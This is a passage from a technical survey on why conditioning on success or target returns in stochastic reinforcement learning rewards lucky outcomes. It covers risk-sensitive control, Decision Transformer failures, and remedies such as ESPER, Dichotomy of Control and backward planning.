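A backup for the average return would add E[V(s')] instead. The logarithm of an average exponential is never below the ordinary average, and it is higher whenever the possible next states differ in value. For small differences,

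log E[exp(V)] ≈ E[V] + Var(V)/2

so the backup adds a bonus of about half the variance. Suppose the driver could swap the £1 ticket for a gamble that costs 60p or £1.60 with equal chance. The gamble costs £1.10 on average, but its variance of 0.25 earns it a bonus of about 0.12. The backup values it at −0.98 and prefers it to a certain −1.

The approximation is inaccurate for a gamble as large as the £10 fine. The exact value of not paying is log 0.500, or −0.69, but the average is −5. As Levine explains, one very good outcome can dominate the backup even if other likely outcomes are terrible.

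This agrees with Levine's picture of an agent that can alter chance events but incurs a penalty for doing so. Given that the driver doesn't pay and the optimal event occurs, the probability of a fine falls from one half to about 1 in 22,000, so the expected fine is almost nothing. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and the true probabilities. Here it is 0.69 nats, which accounts for nearly all of the −0.69. The penalty for assuming that no inspector will come is about log 2, however large the fine. Fixing the transition probabilities at their true values would remove the bonus.

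Control theory has a long-established name for this kind of preference. In *risk-sensitive control*, the controller minimizes

(1/η) log E[exp(η × cost)] ≈ average cost + (η/2) × variance of cost

where η sets the attitude to risk. A positive η penalizes variance and makes the controller risk-averse, while a negative η rewards variance and makes it risk-seeking. If cost is the negative of return, setting η to −1 amounts to maximizing log E[exp(return)], the quantity in Levine's backup. A risk-averse driver with η = 1 would value not paying at −9.31. With η close to zero the value would be −5, and with η = −1 it is −0.69.

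Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, made the connection exact. They added a term to the cost for the randomness of the policy, and proved that the best policy for the resulting problem approaches the conditioned policy as η approaches −1. According to Ito and Kashima, nobody had known what the conditioned policy optimizes when transitions are random. They also show that when transitions are deterministic, the same policy is best for every η they consider. Risk-seeking can help a learner explore, but it is a different goal from getting a high average return.

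### A theorem about rising returns

Karwowski and Douglas use Levine's optimal event. They state, as a "strong return improvement lemma", that the average return never falls from one round of conditioning to the next. The lemma allows random transitions and requires only that rewards are zero or negative. It is false as stated. The parking example meets its conditions if the fine is attached to the state that follows the inspector's visit, but the average return falls from −3 to −3.30.

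Their proof establishes something else. It shows that V, the logarithm of the probability that every remaining step is optimal, never falls in any state. The argument is the familiar step-by-step one, but it stops at V and never connects it to the average return. What it guarantees is that

P(every step optimal) = E[exp(return)]

never falls, and in the parking example this does rise, from 0.434 to 0.444.

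For deterministic transitions the lemma is true, though it needs one more step. Running the conditioned policy then reproduces the conditioned model, so every trajectory has its prior probability multiplied by exp(return), rescaled to sum to one. From a given starting state, the average return therefore changes by

Cov(return, exp(return)) / E[exp(return)]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Since exp(return) always rises with the return, their covariance can't be negative. When transitions are random, the agent can reweight only its actions, and the action with the higher average of exp(return) may have the lower average return.

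The same correction applies to their statement that repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy for the reward if the prior policy allows every action. The driver's prior policy allows both actions, yet repeated conditioning converges to never paying. Neither correction affects their results for yes-or-no success, where the event being conditioned on is the same as the aim.

As with yes-or-no success, when transitions are random, two rounds of conditioning give a different result from one round that assumes two successes at once. Here, assuming two successes means doubling every reward. The driver skips the ticket 65% of the time after two rounds, but 79% of the time after one round with doubled rewards.

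### Conditioning on a target return

A simpler way to define success is to set a target return. Some developers keep only the trajectories with a return above a threshold, or only the best tenth. The Decision Transformer instead conditions on a return exactly equal to the target. It subtracts each reward from the target as the reward is received, so it conditions on the same event throughout the trajectory.

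Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show what can go wrong with a single choice among three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average. The records come from an agent that takes each action a third of the time. Of the recorded trajectories with a reward of exactly 1, two-thirds took the certain payment and one-third took a gamble with an average reward of −2.5. An agent conditioned on a reward of 1 copies these proportions, so its average reward is

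−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17

although it could have had 1 for certain.

More data wouldn't help, because the proportions are already correct. The gamble gives a reward of 1 half the time, so it really is half as good a way of getting exactly 1. But when it fails it loses 6 on average, which brings its overall average to −2.5, and conditioning on a reward of 1 ignores the size of those losses. Paster and colleagues therefore propose conditioning on the average return of groups of trajectories instead.

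The guarantee still holds in this example, since the chance of getting exactly 1 rises from 50% to 83%. The average reward also improves on the original agent's, which was about −2.2 because the other gamble averages about −5. The target is a misleading forecast, and the new policy is far from the best available, but better than the one that produced the data. Further rounds would keep improving it. Each round doubles the odds of the certain payment against the gamble, so after seven rounds the agent would take the certain payment 99% of the time.

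Repetition helps there only because the best action is also the one most likely to hit the target. In the parking example, the highest possible reward is 0, and the driver can get it only by not paying. If the driver conditions on that reward, they never pay after the first round, and further rounds change nothing.

### A label that preserves the aim

Russo gives a definition of success that avoids the mismatch. First rescale the return so that it runs from 0 to 1, and call the result Y. Then label each trajectory a success with probability Y, drawing the label once and keeping it. Under any policy,

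P(success) = E[Y]

so raising the success rate is the same as raising the average return, and the guarantee applies to what the agent wants. Russo calls this a faithful reduction. It is the linear rescaling that Cooper used for influence diagrams in 1988, applied to whole trajectories.

For the driver, Y is (reward + 10)/10. Paying gives a Y of 0.9, while not paying gives either 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5. The table compares this definition of success with three others, each starting from a driver who pays half the time.

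| What counts as success | Chance if the driver pays | Chance if not | Does not pay, after conditioning | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine's optimal event | 0.368 | 0.5 | 57.6% | −3.30 |
| A reward of 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | −5.00 |
| A reward of at least −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 33.3% | −2.33 |
| Russo's faithful label | 0.9 | 0.5 | 35.7% | −2.43 |

The faithful label improves on the prior average of −3, as it must. But the threshold of −1 does slightly better, even though it treats all rewards below −1 the same.

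To see why, write m(a) for the average return after action a, and c(a) for the chance that the trajectory then meets the chosen criterion. Conditioning multiplies each action's prior probability by c(a)/E[c]. The average return therefore changes by

E[m c]/E[c] − E[m] = Cov(m, c)/E[c]

This generalizes the gain formula for a single decision. If the criterion is the aim itself, m and c are the same and their covariance is the variance. Otherwise, the change is negative whenever the criterion tends to favour actions with worse averages.

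Russo compares a stand-in criterion with the faithful label by splitting this effect into two factors:

gain with the stand-in / gain with the faithful label = √(Ĩ/I) × Corr(m, c)

I is the action-influence under the faithful label, and Ĩ is the same measure for the stand-in. The square root measures how much more sharply the stand-in separates the actions. The correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well the stand-in's ranking of the actions matches the true one. In the parking example, the threshold of −1 separates the actions 1.17 times as sharply as the faithful label and matches it perfectly, so its gain is 1.17 times as large. A target of 0 separates them 3.5 times as sharply, but in exactly the wrong direction.

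With only two actions, a criterion either agrees completely or disagrees completely. Russo's own example has 100 arms, which allows for cases in between. Ninety-nine of them have an average reward of 0.5, with most outcomes close to 0 or 1. The remaining arm averages 0.9 and nearly always pays close to that. The prior policy picks among all 100 at random, for an average of 0.504. The distributions that Russo specifies give approximately these results:

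| What counts as success | Discrimination relative to the faithful label | Correlation | Best arm's share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 1 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 6.0 | −0.17 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The best arm's return exceeds 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other arms. A threshold of 0.8 therefore distinguishes it well, and the gain is about 2.6 times what the faithful label achieves. But the volatile arms exceed 0.99 more often than the best arm, which rarely does, so a threshold of 0.99 favours them and leaves the agent worse off than before. The effect switches from a gain to a loss at a threshold of about 0.97. Even the 0.8 threshold captures only about 2% of the available gain in one round, because the best arm starts with 1% of the choices.

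Russo attributes the known failures of very high target returns to this kind of misalignment. Misalignment explains the bad choices in these examples, but it doesn't explain why the forecast is too optimistic even with a faithful label.

A threshold can produce a better policy than the faithful label, but only the faithful label is guaranteed to improve the policy. To know whether a threshold is safe, a developer must either know something about how each action's returns are distributed or test the resulting policy. The same problem can arise when developers keep only a language model's highest-rated answers. If ratings vary by chance, a very high cut-off may favour the kind of answer that divides raters over the kind that most of them like.

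The faithful label also has a drawback, because the gain from conditioning depends on the bottom of the scale. Suppose the driver could lose £1,000 on some other occasion, and the same scale has to cover every occasion. Paying for the ticket then has a Y of 0.999, and not paying has an average Y of 0.995. Conditioning still makes the driver more likely to pay, but it saves less than half a penny per visit. The top of the scale matters much less, because raising it multiplies every chance of success by the same factor, which cancels in the conditioning.

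Over several steps, Russo's formula applies in each state to taking one conditioned action and then following the prior policy. If the covariance is nonnegative in every state, the earlier step-by-step argument shows that the whole conditioned policy has at least as high an average return as the prior policy. The faithful label meets this condition whenever the state includes the reward collected so far. The agent can ignore past rewards with Levine's exponential because they cancel, but they don't cancel on a linear scale.

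## How badly do trained sequence models count on luck, and what helps?

Trained networks do count on luck, and how much this hurts their performance depends on the task. In a simple driving simulation, a Decision Transformer that aimed for the highest recorded return crashed on half its trips. On the usual benchmarks, where actions have nearly predictable results, Decision Transformers do about as well as methods that account for chance. The most successful fixes average over chance outcomes before choosing a target.

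### Optimism at the wheel

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, built the driving simulation. One car follows another along a straight road. On half the trips the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and on the other half it speeds away. The following car gets no advance signal of which will happen. It earns reward for distance travelled and loses 100 for a crash. The training data came from controllers of varying aggressiveness, some of which crashed.

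| Method | Average return | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, best controller's average as target | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Imitation of all the data, no target | 58.0 | 100% |
| Villaflor and colleagues' method | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

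The following car gets the highest return only when it stays close behind a leading car that speeds away. A network conditioned on this return hits the leading car every time that car brakes, and does much worse than a network with no target. A modest target is safe, but it makes the car hold back even when the road ahead is clear. Villaflor and colleagues found a better target by trial and error, but this requires test drives, which learning from recorded data is usually meant to avoid.

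Their own method trains one network to predict the driver's actions, given a short code that sets the driving style, and another to predict how the traffic responds, given a second code that sets the course of events. The planner tries up to 256 combinations of the codes, finds the worst predicted return for each driving style, and picks the style whose worst return is highest. It carries out the first action and then plans again. This stops the planner from assuming that the traffic will respond favorably, but it prepares for the worst predicted outcome instead of the average one. That suits a task where crashes do so much harm. Elsewhere, a small chance of a delay could make the planner reject a route that is much faster on average.

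More realistic tests in the driving simulator CARLA gave mixed results. On 25 routes through an unfamiliar town, the Decision Transformer with the highest target succeeded on 92.0% of trips, against 95.3% for plain imitation, but its success rate varied by about 7 points between training runs. On a harder set of routes, the high target beat imitation, scoring 63.4 against 51.7 overall, with fewer collisions per kilometre. The hand-tuned Decision Transformer scored 70.4 on those routes, slightly above the 68.5 of Villaflor and colleagues' method. Optimism may have caused some of the crashes, but it didn't consistently make the Decision Transformer worse than imitation.

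### Benchmarks that hide the problem

Most tests of return-conditioned networks use Atari games or D4RL, a collection of datasets that includes recordings of simulated robots walking and running. Paster and colleagues point out that these tasks are deterministic or close to it, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again.

On nine D4RL datasets, the Decision Transformer's scores average 63 and those of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) average 64. CQL is a value-based method, so it estimates the average return after each action. It deliberately lowers its estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data. Because it averages over the possible next states, it shouldn't mistake a lucky outcome for a good action. The Decision Transformer nearly matches it, so these tests would give a developer little reason to worry about luck.

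Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how close to deterministic a task has to be. Suppose a trajectory has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Every action has a usual result, and something else happens with probability at most ε. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded trajectories reach the target return. If the network learns the conditioned policy exactly, and the agent subtracts each reward from its target as it goes, then

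target − average return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

In a ten-step task with a maximum return of 10 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unusual result, the average return falls short of the target by at most 1.2 if 10% of trajectories reach that target. If only 1% reach it, the bound rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10.

When few trajectories reach the target, unlikely accidents can account for a large share of those successes. In the simplest example, the only action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Every recorded trajectory with a return of 1 was lucky, and an agent that aims for 1 gets ε on average. An agent with a very ambitious target can therefore be misled even when the task is almost deterministic.

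Return conditioning can also fail when every action has a predictable result, so that luck plays no part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a point wandering at random around such a plane, with a reward of 1 in a central goal, −1 in a ring around it, and 0 elsewhere. The ring was larger than the goal, so even walks that reached the goal tended to spend more time in the ring. Few if any recorded walks had a positive return, and the return-conditioned networks never learned to get one.

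These networks also have trouble with *stitching*, which means combining the good parts of different trajectories. If one recorded trajectory reaches a junction and turns the wrong way, while another starts elsewhere and turns the right way at the same junction, a value-based method can join the start of the first to the end of the second. Return conditioning generally can't, because it labels each trajectory with that trajectory's own total return.

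A model can also fail without counting on luck when its target is higher than any return in the data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance drops sharply with such targets, by an amount that depends on the data and the network's design. So a Decision Transformer that loses to CQL, or does badly with a high target, has not necessarily counted on luck.

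### When can an agent reach its target every time?

Paster and colleagues looked for targets that a conditioned policy reaches on every attempt. Their theorem says that a target has this property exactly when, for every history of states and actions that can lead to the target,

P(s' | history, a, target reached) = P(s' | history, a)

with both probabilities taken from the recorded behaviour. In other words, learning that the target was reached says nothing extra about chance events. A high return from gambling fails this test, because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

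If conditioning leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, the agent will always reach the target. Its trajectories then have the same distribution as the conditioned model's, as in deterministic tasks, and the conditioned model's trajectories all reach the target.

But the theorem is only half right, because the condition isn't necessary. Suppose the woman's bus always gets her to the train on time when the road is clear. In a jam, she always catches the train if she runs and never does if she stays on the bus. The road is clear half the time, and out of habit she runs in half of all jams. Conditioning on success raises the probability of a clear road from 1/2 to 2/3, which violates the condition. Yet under the conditioned policy she runs in every jam, so she catches the train every evening.

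The last step of the proof wrongly treats the conditioned policy's trajectories as if they were the old policy's successful ones. Reaching the target every time requires only the weaker condition that no chance event following the conditioned policy's actions can make the target impossible. Conditioning may change the probability of a jam, as long as it doesn't rule jams out.

The stronger condition is still useful for forecasting, because when it holds, the average of any other quantity in the successful records, such as how early the woman gets home, is also the average she will get.

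The theorem holds only if the agent remembers its history. An earlier version omitted this condition, and *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample with no chance events. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the target is to make the same choice both times. The successful trajectories contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s at each step, so an agent that has forgotten its first choice makes the second at random and misses the target half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, though they report that agents without memory work well in practice.

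### How ESPER removes luck from the target

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of similar trajectories. It works in three phases.

In the first phase, a network reads each recorded trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. Two other networks help to train it. One predicts the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, and the clustering network is trained to make these predictions accurate. The other predicts the next state from the history, the action and the cluster, and the clustering network is trained to make these predictions poor. The clusters therefore come to describe what the agent did, while revealing as little as possible about how chance events turned out. Without the first objective, the network could meet the second by putting every trajectory in the same cluster.

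In the second phase, another network learns the average return in each cluster. In the third, ESPER trains a Decision Transformer as usual, but labels each trajectory with its cluster's average return instead of its own.

In the gambling problem from the previous section, an ideal clustering groups trajectories by action. The cluster averages are −5, −2.5 and 1. When a developer asks for an average of 1, the only action that matches is the one with the certain payment.

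The researchers also built two harder tests. The first is Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block in the right-hand column. Half the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always plays in that column, relying on the opponent not to block. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The second is a version of the sliding-tile game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player scores 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. Its data mix random play with games by a trained expert.

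The table gives each method's best average score over three training runs. The highest possible average is 1 in every task.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In a further test, return conditioning did no better with all of a five-million-step dataset than with 5% of it, while ESPER came closer to its targets as the data grew. On the nine D4RL datasets, where luck has little effect, ESPER's scores average 64, almost the same as those of the other two methods.

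ESPER's clustering fails if the network can't learn to predict the next state reasonably well. ESPER also trains networks against each other, which is often unstable. Paster and colleagues also had to tune the number of clusters and the balance between the two kinds of credit for each task.

### Luck or slow improvement?

ESPER clearly beats return conditioning on these tests, but removing luck may not be the only reason. It also lets a developer choose the highest cluster average, which is a form of maximizing, whereas return conditioning only shifts the recorded behaviour towards success.

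Paster and colleagues write that return conditioning can't average more than 0.2 in Connect Four. A simpler network they tested scored close to that, at 0.24, but their transformer scored 0.80. As a rough estimate, if the nearly perfect player always wins and the right-column player wins a fifth of the time, one in six recorded wins comes from the right-column player. An agent that copied the wins in these proportions would average about 0.73, close to the transformer's score. So the transformer may have learned the conditioned policy quite well, and one round of conditioning doesn't remove all the bad play.

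In the game 2048, every return is 0 or 1, so aiming for a return of 1 is the same as conditioning on success. The mismatch that Russo blames for such failures is therefore absent, and the result looks more like slow improvement. The averages that ESPER learned in 2048 matched the skill levels of the players who produced the data, so asking for the highest average amounts to asking for expert play.

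A fairer comparison would include several rounds of success conditioning, with new games after each round. If return conditioning caught up with ESPER, slow improvement would explain the gap. Network errors could also cause it, and as in the tic-tac-toe experiment, we can't tell which is responsible from the scores alone.

### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues' method also keeps luck out of the target, but the agent never aims for a return. Instead, a network compresses the next 20 steps of each recorded trajectory into a code, z. The policy learns to predict the agent's actions from the history and the code. The code must satisfy two conditions at every step:

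MI(reward; z | history, a) = 0

MI(s'; z | history, a) = 0

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The code can therefore describe the agent's later actions, but it can't help predict the reward or the next state once the history and the present action are known.

To keep information about luck out of the code, another network is trained to distinguish the real reward and next state from alternatives drawn from elsewhere in the data. If the code helps that network distinguish them, it contains information about luck, and training penalizes the network that produced it. An older approach limited how much information of any kind the code could hold about the future. A tight limit removes useful information about actions, while a loose one leaves in information about luck. Yang and colleagues think Villaflor and colleagues' codes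 still contain information about luck.

To use the trained policy, the agent samples many codes, predicts the average return for each, and follows the code with the highest prediction. Yang and colleagues prove that these predictions are accurate if the networks learn perfectly and chance events have the same probabilities in the data as in the real environment. The second requirement excludes records like the stock trader's, where the expert knew something the agent doesn't. The guarantee covers the average return, not every trajectory, so it can also hold for an agent without memory. In the example with two choices, such an agent may produce the wrong pairs, but it makes each choice as often as the recorded agents did, so its average return matches theirs if rewards depend only on the present state and action.

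Apart from the error in the original theorem, Yang and colleagues make two objections to ESPER. ESPER keeps its clusters from predicting next states but doesn't keep them from predicting random rewards, so luck can still enter through the rewards. It also conditions on a cluster's average return instead of on the cluster itself. If one driver avoids an obstacle by steering left and another does equally well by steering right, ESPER gives both the same label, and a policy that mixes their actions may steer neither way.

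Dichotomy of Control first tested its method on a bandit with two arms. The better arm pays 1 with probability 1 − p but appears in only a fraction p of the records, while the other pays 1 with probability p. When p is 0.1, for example, the better arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up 10% of the records, and a return-conditioned policy that aims for 1 picks each arm half the time. The paper's method came close to the best possible average reward for every p tested between 0.1 and 0.5.

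Return conditioning works as it should on this bandit, although Yang and colleagues describe the bandit as a worst case for it. One round of conditioning raises the average reward from 0.18 to 0.50, and two more would raise it to 0.82 and then 0.89, out of a possible 0.90. The bandit tests how well a method can find a good action that is rare in the data.

The next test was FrozenLake, a small grid of ice on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The researchers varied both how slippery the ice was and how often the recorded agent acted at random. When 30% of the recorded actions were random, Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer did about equally well at every level of slipperiness. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better. At 70%, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. Since its advantage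 depended so heavily on data quality, choosing the best code probably contributed at least as much as removing luck.

Dichotomy of Control also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with random disturbances added to their actions, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still can't stitch trajectories together.

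### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In the clearest recent test, a Decision Transformer controlling a simulated mobile phone network coped with users' random movements but did badly once its rewards also became random. Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026), in *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, simulated five users and three base stations. The agent adjusts how strong a signal each station requires before a user can connect. The randomness comes from the users' movements and from *fading*, random changes in signal strength that affect the rewards but not the state.

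They compared CQL, the Decision Transformer, and a Decision Transformer with a critic. The critic is a second network that predicts the average return after each action, and training favours actions whose predicted average is higher than the recorded return. On the scale below, 0 is random play and 100 is the expert that supplied half of the data.

| Conditions | Decision Transformer | With a critic | CQL |
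|---|---|---|---|
| Limited movement | 95.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| Wide movement | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Wide movement and fading | 47.7 | 80.4 | 94.0 |

Each score averages only 30 trajectories, which varied widely. The 3-point gap between CQL and the Decision Transformer under wide movement could easily be due to chance. The 46-point gap with fading is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap between CQL and the version with a critic is too small to be sure about.

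Fading makes some mediocre trajectories look excellent, which should mislead a return-conditioned network, according to the theory. But it also makes the Decision Transformer's running target jump around while the agent acts, because the program subtracts each noisy reward from that target. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Another result does suggest that lucky trajectories lower the Decision Transformer's score. Under wide movement without fading, removing half of the expert's trajectories cut the score from 81.5 to 59.9. Also removing half of the mediocre trajectories raised it to 73.2. With fewer mediocre trajectories, a larger share of high returns comes from the expert rather than from luck. CQL scored about 81 in both cases.

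There is less evidence about diffusion planners, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a whole trajectory. They can be optimistic because they generate the states along with the actions. But An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, test their new planner on D4RL, and *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) uses only deterministic transitions in its planning experiments. *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models* (2023) added randomness to D4RL's walking-robot tasks. Every method did significantly worse, but a planner that replanned when it detected that events had departed from its plan did comparatively well. Replanning helps an agent recover from bad luck, but it can't undo a mistaken first action.

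*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studies a different way for chance to affect later decisions, through the lessons that some language-model agents write themselves after each task and read before the next. In 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, one of which had worked 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. A model read a record of one run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the lesson, the result of that run and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

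After reading a lesson from a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent, since a recent failure could otherwise be a sign of a continuing fault. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect, so the lessons made the models too wary of the better tool rather than too optimistic about the worse one. The study changed only what the models read, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained the models on their successful runs.

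Asking the models to judge each decision by what was known beforehand reduced the figure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Giving them the same instruction for successes and failures, and letting them say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

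## How can the inference be changed so that only actions are conditioned?

An agent with a model of its environment can hold the transition probabilities at their true values and let only its policy change. This removes the extra value that conditioning gives to lucky outcomes, but early choices remain too cautious because they rely on outdated beliefs about later actions. To fix this, the agent has to solve its decisions from last to first.

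When success is a yes-or-no event, only the agent's forecast needs correcting, and the agent can correct it by calculating how often the conditioned policy succeeds under the true transition probabilities. The man going to the airport then correctly expects to succeed 44.8% of the time. When the agent conditions on the exponential of its return, luck distorts the choice of action itself. Levine gives a correction for that case.

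### Freezing the transition probabilities

An agent that follows a policy π in the real environment produces trajectories with probability

q(trajectory) = Π π(a|s) P(s'|s, a)

The agent can choose π but not P. Assuming that every step is optimal gives a different distribution:

p₊(trajectory) = Π π₀(a|s) P(s'|s, a) × exp(return) / P(every step optimal)

When chance matters, the agent usually can't produce p₊ with any policy, because p₊ contains altered transition probabilities. Levine therefore looks for the policy whose q comes closest to p₊, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q/p₊) over the agent's own trajectories. The true transition probabilities appear in both q and p₊ and cancel. This leaves

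log P(every step optimal) − E[return] + E[Σ log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s))]

The policy has no effect on the first term, so the closest policy maximizes

E[return] − E[Σ log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s))]

The subtracted part is a penalty for departing from the prior policy. With Levine's equal prior probabilities, the penalty becomes a bonus for random behaviour, so this approach is usually called *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*.

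To maximize the whole expression, the agent works backwards. Suppose it knows V(s'), the best score it can get from each next state. An action earns its reward and then leads to each s' with the true probability, so its value is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s')]

Within a state, the agent has to balance these values against the charge. The best balance and its score are

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)) / exp(V(s))

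V(s) = log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a))

The policy still has the form of Bayes' rule. The only change is in the backup, where the ordinary average E[V(s')] replaces log E[exp(V(s'))] and the bonus for variance disappears.

For the driver who could skip a £1 ticket and risk a £10 fine, the value of not paying falls from −0.69 to −5, its true average. The probability of not paying becomes

exp(−5) / (exp(−1) + exp(−5)) = 1.8%

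compared with 57.6% under plain conditioning. The average loss falls from £3.30 to £1.07. The unit of money still affects how strongly the driver prefers to pay, but it no longer affects which action the method favours:

| Unit for the rewards | Does not pay, plain conditioning | Does not pay, transitions frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Pence | 100% | 0% |
| Pounds | 57.6% | 1.8% |
| Tens of pounds | 43.0% | 40.1% |
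| Hundreds of pounds | 49.0% | 49.0% |

The size of the fine matters again too. With a fine of a million pounds, a driver who freezes the transitions would always pay.

This is *variational inference*, which replaces a distribution with the closest member of a more restricted family. It differs from plain conditioning, which weights a trajectory only by what happens in it, so an evening without a fine gets full weight, however likely the fine was. With the transitions frozen, the weight of not paying depends on the average over both outcomes. Someone could invent an event that has probability exp(−5) whenever the driver doesn't pay, and condition on that, but they would need to know the average first to define the event.

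The divergence also explains why the correction is so large. In p₊, a driver who doesn't pay gets a fine about once in 22,000 visits. A real driver who doesn't pay gets one on half of visits, so the trajectories that come from not paying are distributed very differently from p₊. The mismatch averages 4.31 nats, which is the difference between −0.69 and −5.

The policy from plain conditioning is also a closest fit to p₊, but the average is taken over p₊'s trajectories instead of the agent's own, so the policy imitates successes. Because p₊ contains almost no fines, fines barely affect this average.

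Levine's repair needs finite rewards. If a missed train counts as failure, the return of a failed evening is log 0, which is minus infinity. The woman can miss her train whatever she does, so every policy has an average return of minus infinity and the method can't rank them. She could instead give catching the train a reward of 1 and missing it a reward of 0. If she has a 50% chance of catching it by bus and 60% on foot, the share of evenings she takes the bus would then fall from 80% to 78%, about the same as under plain conditioning.

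### Why the runner is still too cautious

Freezing the transitions changes nothing in the mountain race, where the runner chooses between a ridge with one fatal branch and a slower forest path. Each action there has only one possible result if the forest's 3/4 chance of success is treated as a reward of log 0.75 for a late finish. The average over next states then has only one term, so both backups give the same answer and the runner still takes the ridge 40% of the time.

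Under Levine's objective, taking the ridge 40% of the time is correct. The prior policy picks each branch of the ridge half the time, so always picking the safe one lowers the score by log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the forest, the runner can keep to the prior policy at the fork and lose only 0.29 for finishing late. The ridge is the better route, but the penalty for departing from the prior policy makes it score lower than the forest. A runner who took the ridge 57% of the time would succeed more often but score −0.53, compared with −0.47 for one who took it 40% of the time.

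Whether the penalty for departing from earlier behavior counts as an error depends on its purpose. A developer who wants a language model to keep writing much as it did before might want the penalty, but the runner has no reason to care how he used to choose at the fork.

The driver can make the charge matter less by lowering the temperature. If he multiplies all the rewards by ten, he takes the ridge 90% of the time. This is safe once the transitions are held fixed. Under plain conditioning, the same change would make him skip the ticket more than 99.9% of the time, because larger rewards also increase the effect of the bonus for luck.

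### Solving the last decision first

The runner can also correct his beliefs about the fork before he uses them to make the earlier choice. He first conditions his choice at the fork on success and finds that he will always take the safe branch. He then replaces the prior policy in the model with this one and conditions the earlier choice on success. This gives the coherent policy that Karwowski and Douglas describe, which takes the ridge 57% of the time and succeeds 89% of the time. If the runner maximizes at each step instead, he always takes the ridge and always succeeds.

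The benefit grows with the number of later decisions. In the card game from Douglas and colleagues, when ten more diamonds must follow the first, a player who uses plain conditioning opens with a diamond only 0.2% of the time. If the player instead chooses the last card first and works backward, the chance of success is 1 after a diamond and 0.5 after a heart, so the player opens with a diamond 67% of the time. The overall success rate rises from 50% to 83%.

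But a more accurate value doesn't always give a better policy, because conditioning doesn't maximize. If the woman whose bus may get stuck settles what she will do in a jam before choosing at the office, she values the bus at 58.1% instead of 51.5%, and takes it on 79.5% of evenings instead of 77.4%. Walking still works 60% of the time, so her success rate falls slightly, from 58.51% to 58.47%. Her old error of undervaluing the bus had pushed her towards walking, which was the better choice. If she maximizes at each step, she always runs from a jam, which raises the bus's success rate to 80%, so she always takes it.

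Solving backwards, like ordinary conditioning, guarantees a success rate no lower than the prior policy's. It saves little time if the agent plans to repeat the whole procedure anyway. By solving backwards each time, the runner passes 99% on the ridge in the sixteenth round instead of the nineteenth.

In 1988, Cooper described a backward method that values a decision by averaging over what the decision maker will observe next, maximizing over the following decision for each possible observation, and continuing this way to the last decision. Cooper acknowledged that its general form dated back to Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming in the 1950s.

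Shachter and Peot showed how to do the same thing with repeated conditioning. In one of their examples, a person chooses a television station, watches its weather forecast and then decides whether to bring an umbrella. The procedure starts with the umbrella decision, conditioning on success to find the more probable choice for each station and forecast. It then gives each of those choices probability 1, in place of the equal prior probabilities, and conditions on success again to choose the station.

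The procedure therefore assumes success once for each decision and keeps only the chosen action. It discards what the assumption implied about the weather, so the next calculation starts from the true probabilities. Because Shachter and Peot also rescale values linearly, their method gives no extra weight to lucky outcomes and would have the driver pay for the ticket.

The order of the operations matters. In the umbrella problem, the calculation has to pick the best umbrella choice for each forecast and then average over forecasts:

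Σ max, with the sum over forecasts and the maximum over umbrella choices inside it.

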